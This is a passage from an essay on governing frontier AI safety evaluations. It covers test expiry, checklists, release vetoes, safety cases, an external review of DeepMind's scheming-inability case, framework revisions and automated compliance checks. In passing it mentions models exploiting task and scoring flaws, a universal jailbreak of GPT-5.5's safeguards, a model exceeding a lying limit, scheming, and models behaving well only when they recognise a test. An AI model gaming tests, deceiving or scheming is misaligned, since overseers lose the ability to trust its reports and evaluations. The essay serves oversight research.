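OpenAI recommends that third-party evaluators report which claim a test was meant to support, how much effort went into eliciting the model's abilities and how they looked for distortions. These details can matter a great deal. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After its staff excluded successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the tasks or their scoring, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Scores can also be too low. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised a model's budget on a hacking test from 10 million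 to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising, so the score was only a lower limit on what the model could do.

### Expiry conditions and owners

Staff can easily lose track of a warning that a test has saturated, as seems to have happened with LAB-Bench. If the test has an expiry condition, its result lapses unless someone renews it.

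Anthropic's policy used to call, roughly, for a new comprehensive assessment when a model was notably stronger than the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had built up. "Notably stronger" meant a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with efficiency. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with risk reports every three to six months. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their safety frameworks, found that Anthropic announced the new schedule without mentioning that it had dropped the fourfold trigger. A fixed schedule is easier to check, but a much stronger model can arrive a week after the last report.

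Giving each test an expiry date helps keep unneeded tests from accumulating, because the test lapses unless its owner argues for keeping it. The owner should be a named person rather than a team. The Future of Life Institute has urged Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and make clear who has the authority to decide.

Some of the best tests are too slow for a short expiry date. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, wrote that laboratory studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Such a study can still be useful if it finds that the older model gives dangerous help, since that is evidence that its stronger successors do too. A finding that the older model doesn't give such help is little evidence about its successors. Owners can renew a test out of habit, so renewal should require a reason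 to think that the test still separates dangerous models from acceptable ones.

### Short lists with an open question

Surgery offers some evidence on how to keep people using a checklist properly. *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery* (Gillespie and Marshall, 2015) reviewed 35 studies of how hospitals introduced these checklists. It concluded that teams were more likely to keep using them when doctors led the introduction and when the staff who would use them helped adapt them.

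The evidence on team training is weaker than the training's popularity suggests. Sixteen of the studies mentioned educational sessions but gave little or no detail about their number or content. In some hospitals nurses had to attend while doctors did not, which seems unlikely to get the whole team talking. Measured compliance with the check before the first cut ranged from 19% to 100%. The review covers whether teams use the list, not whether training or adaptation improves patients' outcomes. No study that checked for lasting use followed teams for more than a year.

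Local adaptation can also backfire, as it did in Canadian hospitals whose changes removed the need for the team to talk. A developer might therefore let its evaluators cut checklist items that don't fit their work, but not the open question that makes them think aloud. The rest of the checklist can be short and limited to questions with definite answers, such as which version of the model was tested. The open question could come from the explain-back interview, such as how a dangerous model might have passed the test. Engineers and executives could practise answering it together.

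People will eventually copy the previous answer to an open question as readily as they tick a box. Changing the question now and then would help, and so would giving the answers to someone likely to challenge them.

### Power to stop a release

An evaluation's findings make no difference if the model launches before anyone acts on them. When AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. A universal jailbreak is a single method that bypasses safeguards on many kinds of request. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its other outside testers had confirmed this. OpenAI may have been right, but AISI could not properly test the final version and had no power to delay the release until it could.

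The Future of Life Institute recommends removing OpenAI leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, which would in effect give the group a veto. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require its board to approve any model above a certain capability level. Board members don't usually have a launch date to meet, though they do have an interest in the company's revenue.

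Someone who can veto a release will probably delay too much if people blame her for accidents but not for delays. If her job or her next contract depends on the company, she may never use the veto at all. A milder arrangement would let executives overrule her, but only in writing and if they publish their reasons. A mistaken veto then couldn't block a release indefinitely, and it would be harder for executives to quietly ignore a sound one.

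### Safety cases in place of lists

A checklist records which steps people took but not why those steps should be enough. A safety case has to supply that argument.

In the example from Clymer and colleagues, the main claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of a certain kind of harm above a set level. One of the supporting claims is that the tests make the safeguards look no stronger than they are. That depends in turn on several others:

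- The test requests resemble what an attacker would ask for.
- The testers are more skilled, on average, than the novices the developer is worried about.
- The model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

A reader who doubts the last claim can trace which conclusions depend on it, which she couldn't do from a line reading "red-teaming completed".

People can also fill in a safety case by rote, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft. A team can copy the argument it wrote for the last model and update the scores. The result would look better reasoned than a checklist, so it might create more false assurance.

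### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm through scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. To cause such harm, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of the two.

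*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six people spent about a day a week for three months examining the safety case. Each reviewer first read it alone and noted concerns. Together they worked out how a model inside Google might cause severe harm, searched every step of the argument for flaws and weighed the evidence. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset any bias in the people who had written the case. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little involvement.

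The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had informed the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

They also disputed the premise about stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Both were accidents, and nobody had hidden anything. Knight's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as severe. But the CrowdStrike failure seems to undermine the premise, because a model that slipped in one equally harmful change might not need exceptional stealth either.

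The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They didn't quantify this because they found the likelihoods too subjective.

The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases, arguments that the safety case can't justify deployment. One concerns the tests, and another concerns DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. In the third, they argue that no evaluation of a model can justify deploying a system capable of severe harm without assurance about the process and the organisation behind it. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require both kinds of assurance. A low score means less if nobody can confirm that staff tested the right version, or that an engineer with doubts could have raised them.

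This seems right, though other industries requiring it doesn't prove that it works. Auditors can also give assurance about processes by rote, so this assurance should supplement the tests and not replace them.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for an unusually explicit argument and considered most of the gaps typical of the field. They judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it as research. The bigger practical problem is that the review took three months and appeared ten months after Gemini's model card. To inform a deployment decision, a review like this would have to start while the model was still in training.

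### Rules against judgment

A fixed rule can get a company to do work it would otherwise put off. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that such policies were meant to be "forcing functions". If a company has declared that a model above a certain level is unsafe without certain protections, it has to build those protections in time. Anthropic reports that this worked for biological and chemical weapons, where it developed better filters to comply with its own policy. A reviewer who wants to object can also point to the rule when everyone else is keen to launch.

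Supporters of judgment reply that nobody knows where to set the threshold. In biology, Anthropic found its models in a "zone of ambiguity", where quick tests could not support a strong argument that the risk was either low or high. A fixed cutoff in the middle of that zone would have made the answer look more certain than it was. Rules can also distort what a company admits, a point Williams and Freund make about the burdensome thresholds in Anthropic's old policy.

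Judgment, however, is easily swayed. Anthropic now sets its own safety goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact from its risk reports. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't honour. They still consider the reliance on self-reporting a weakness.

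A developer can also rewrite its rules. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky responded to a similar complaint by saying he would never have agreed to a policy that could change only in its details. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July.

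Zhu traced commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks by seven developers. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. xAI replaced its numerical limit on how often a model may lie, which Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded, with general criteria. Meta's rule for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Where a developer had published an account of its revision, readers could not clearly identify 64% of the changes from it. Under a more generous standard, the figure was 30%.

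These figures don't show that developers became less careful overall, because developers also added 173 commitments and some of the weakened rules may have been bad ones. Zhu relied on AI models for much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. Still, rules that companies can loosen this often don't seem like a firm constraint.

Much of the disagreement is about who may make exceptions. A developer could follow the rule by default and use judgment to depart from it, provided it records each departure. Zhu proposes a similar duty for revisions, requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the rules. California requires a justification and the EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog, but neither requires a list of every change. With a list, outsiders would notice sooner if a company weakened its rules, though the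 list wouldn't prevent it.

### Checks that run themselves

Software can take over some of the rote work. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to turn policy documents into machine-readable rules, which other programs can then use as checks. The system extracted 427 distinct rules from four documents and classed 58.8% of them as testable. The share was 85.7% for an American health-privacy rule but only 33.3% for the parts of the EU AI Act it processed. Many of the Act's duties apparently have no clear pass or fail condition.

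Checks with a definite answer are well suited to automation. A program that compares the tested version with the release version runs the same way every time, and it can block the launch if they differ. Engineers then have more time for the questions that need thought.

When a company automates a check, everyone may forget what the check was for. One of the system's steps merges rules that appear to say the same thing. It merged two duties from the AI Act, one to verify that other data would not be enough to detect bias and one to keep records explaining why alternatives would not work. Datla and colleagues consider these the same obligation, but a company could meet the second by writing a paragraph without doing the work that the first requires. A person who understood the Act might have kept them separate. If the company automates the check and that person moves to another job, the program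 will keep approving written explanations even when nobody has done the verification.

Barrett and Bloomfield's team mention a related risk, that over-reliance on AI could weaken an organisation's defences, which a later model could then exploit. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly understanding fades after a team automates its checks. As a precaution, teams could make a named person responsible for each automated check. Once or twice a year, that person would explain the check and try to make it fail using planted defects.

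### Testing the developer's understanding

In 2023 Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, proposed that evaluations measure how well developers understand their models. Developers would have to demonstrate that they know what their model is doing and why, since a model that recognises a test can pass it just by behaving well.

Passing such a test could be one of the conditions for building a larger model, an approach that *RSPs are pauses done right* calls "evaluation-gated scaling". The test would also address ritual compliance more directly than any other measure here, because a developer could not pass by completing a procedure that taught its staff nothing.

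Understanding is hard to measure. An evaluation could require a developer to predict how its model will behave in situations that outsiders choose, or to find a fault planted in a similar model. Either would be harder to fake than a written explanation. But a team could predict ordinary behaviour very well and still miss something that happens once in a million uses. If the standard were high enough to rule that out, probably no developer could meet it today. Regulators would then have to choose between halting development and accepting a lower standard, as they would under *Declare and Justify*.

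### One checklist line, rewritten

Suppose a developer's release form has a checkbox labelled "Biological capability evaluation completed". Staff can tick it once the evaluation is finished, whatever the result, and ticking it only permits them to go on to the next line.

In this invented example, the developer wants to release a small model without the strict biology filters that it uses on its flagship. (For the flagship, which it already treats as dangerous, it should replace the line with a test of the filters.) The new line might look like this:

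| Part of the line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Without the strict filters, the model gives a novice at most minor help towards a biological weapon |
| Decision | Whether to release it with standard or strict filters |
| Test | 200 unpublished questions on laboratory troubleshooting, with search and laboratory software, after two weeks of specialist work to raise the score |
| Refusals | Count as correct answers |
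| Main assumption | A model that can't troubleshoot laboratory work can't guide a novice through it |
| Open question | How could a model that would help an attacker have scored under 20%? |
| Owner | A named biologist who doesn't report to the launch manager and can hold the release |
| Expiry | After any further training, any new tools or four months |

The developer also agrees on the consequences before anyone runs the test:

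| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| Under 20% | Standard filters are enough, unless the answer to the open question gives the owner a reason to hold the release |
| 20% to 50% | Strict filters, at least until a trial with novices is complete |
| Over 50% | Strict filters, and no release until outside testers have tried to get past them and confirmed the repairs |
| Test unfinished or faulty | The same as over 50% |

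The percentages are made up, and a real developer would have to justify its own. It could start by testing a model it already knows offers serious help. If that model scored 25%, a threshold of 20% would leave very little margin.

The test can still become uninformative if several small models in a row score over 50%, because its result will be the same every time. The owner should then retire it and make strict filters the standard, unless she can find a harder test on which the models' results differ.

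Suppose the small model answers 28 of the 200 questions correctly and refuses 40. Its raw score is 14%, which would allow standard filters, but it scores 34% if the refusals are counted as correct. The launch manager can release the model with strict filters or wait while the team repeats the test on a version that doesn't refuse.
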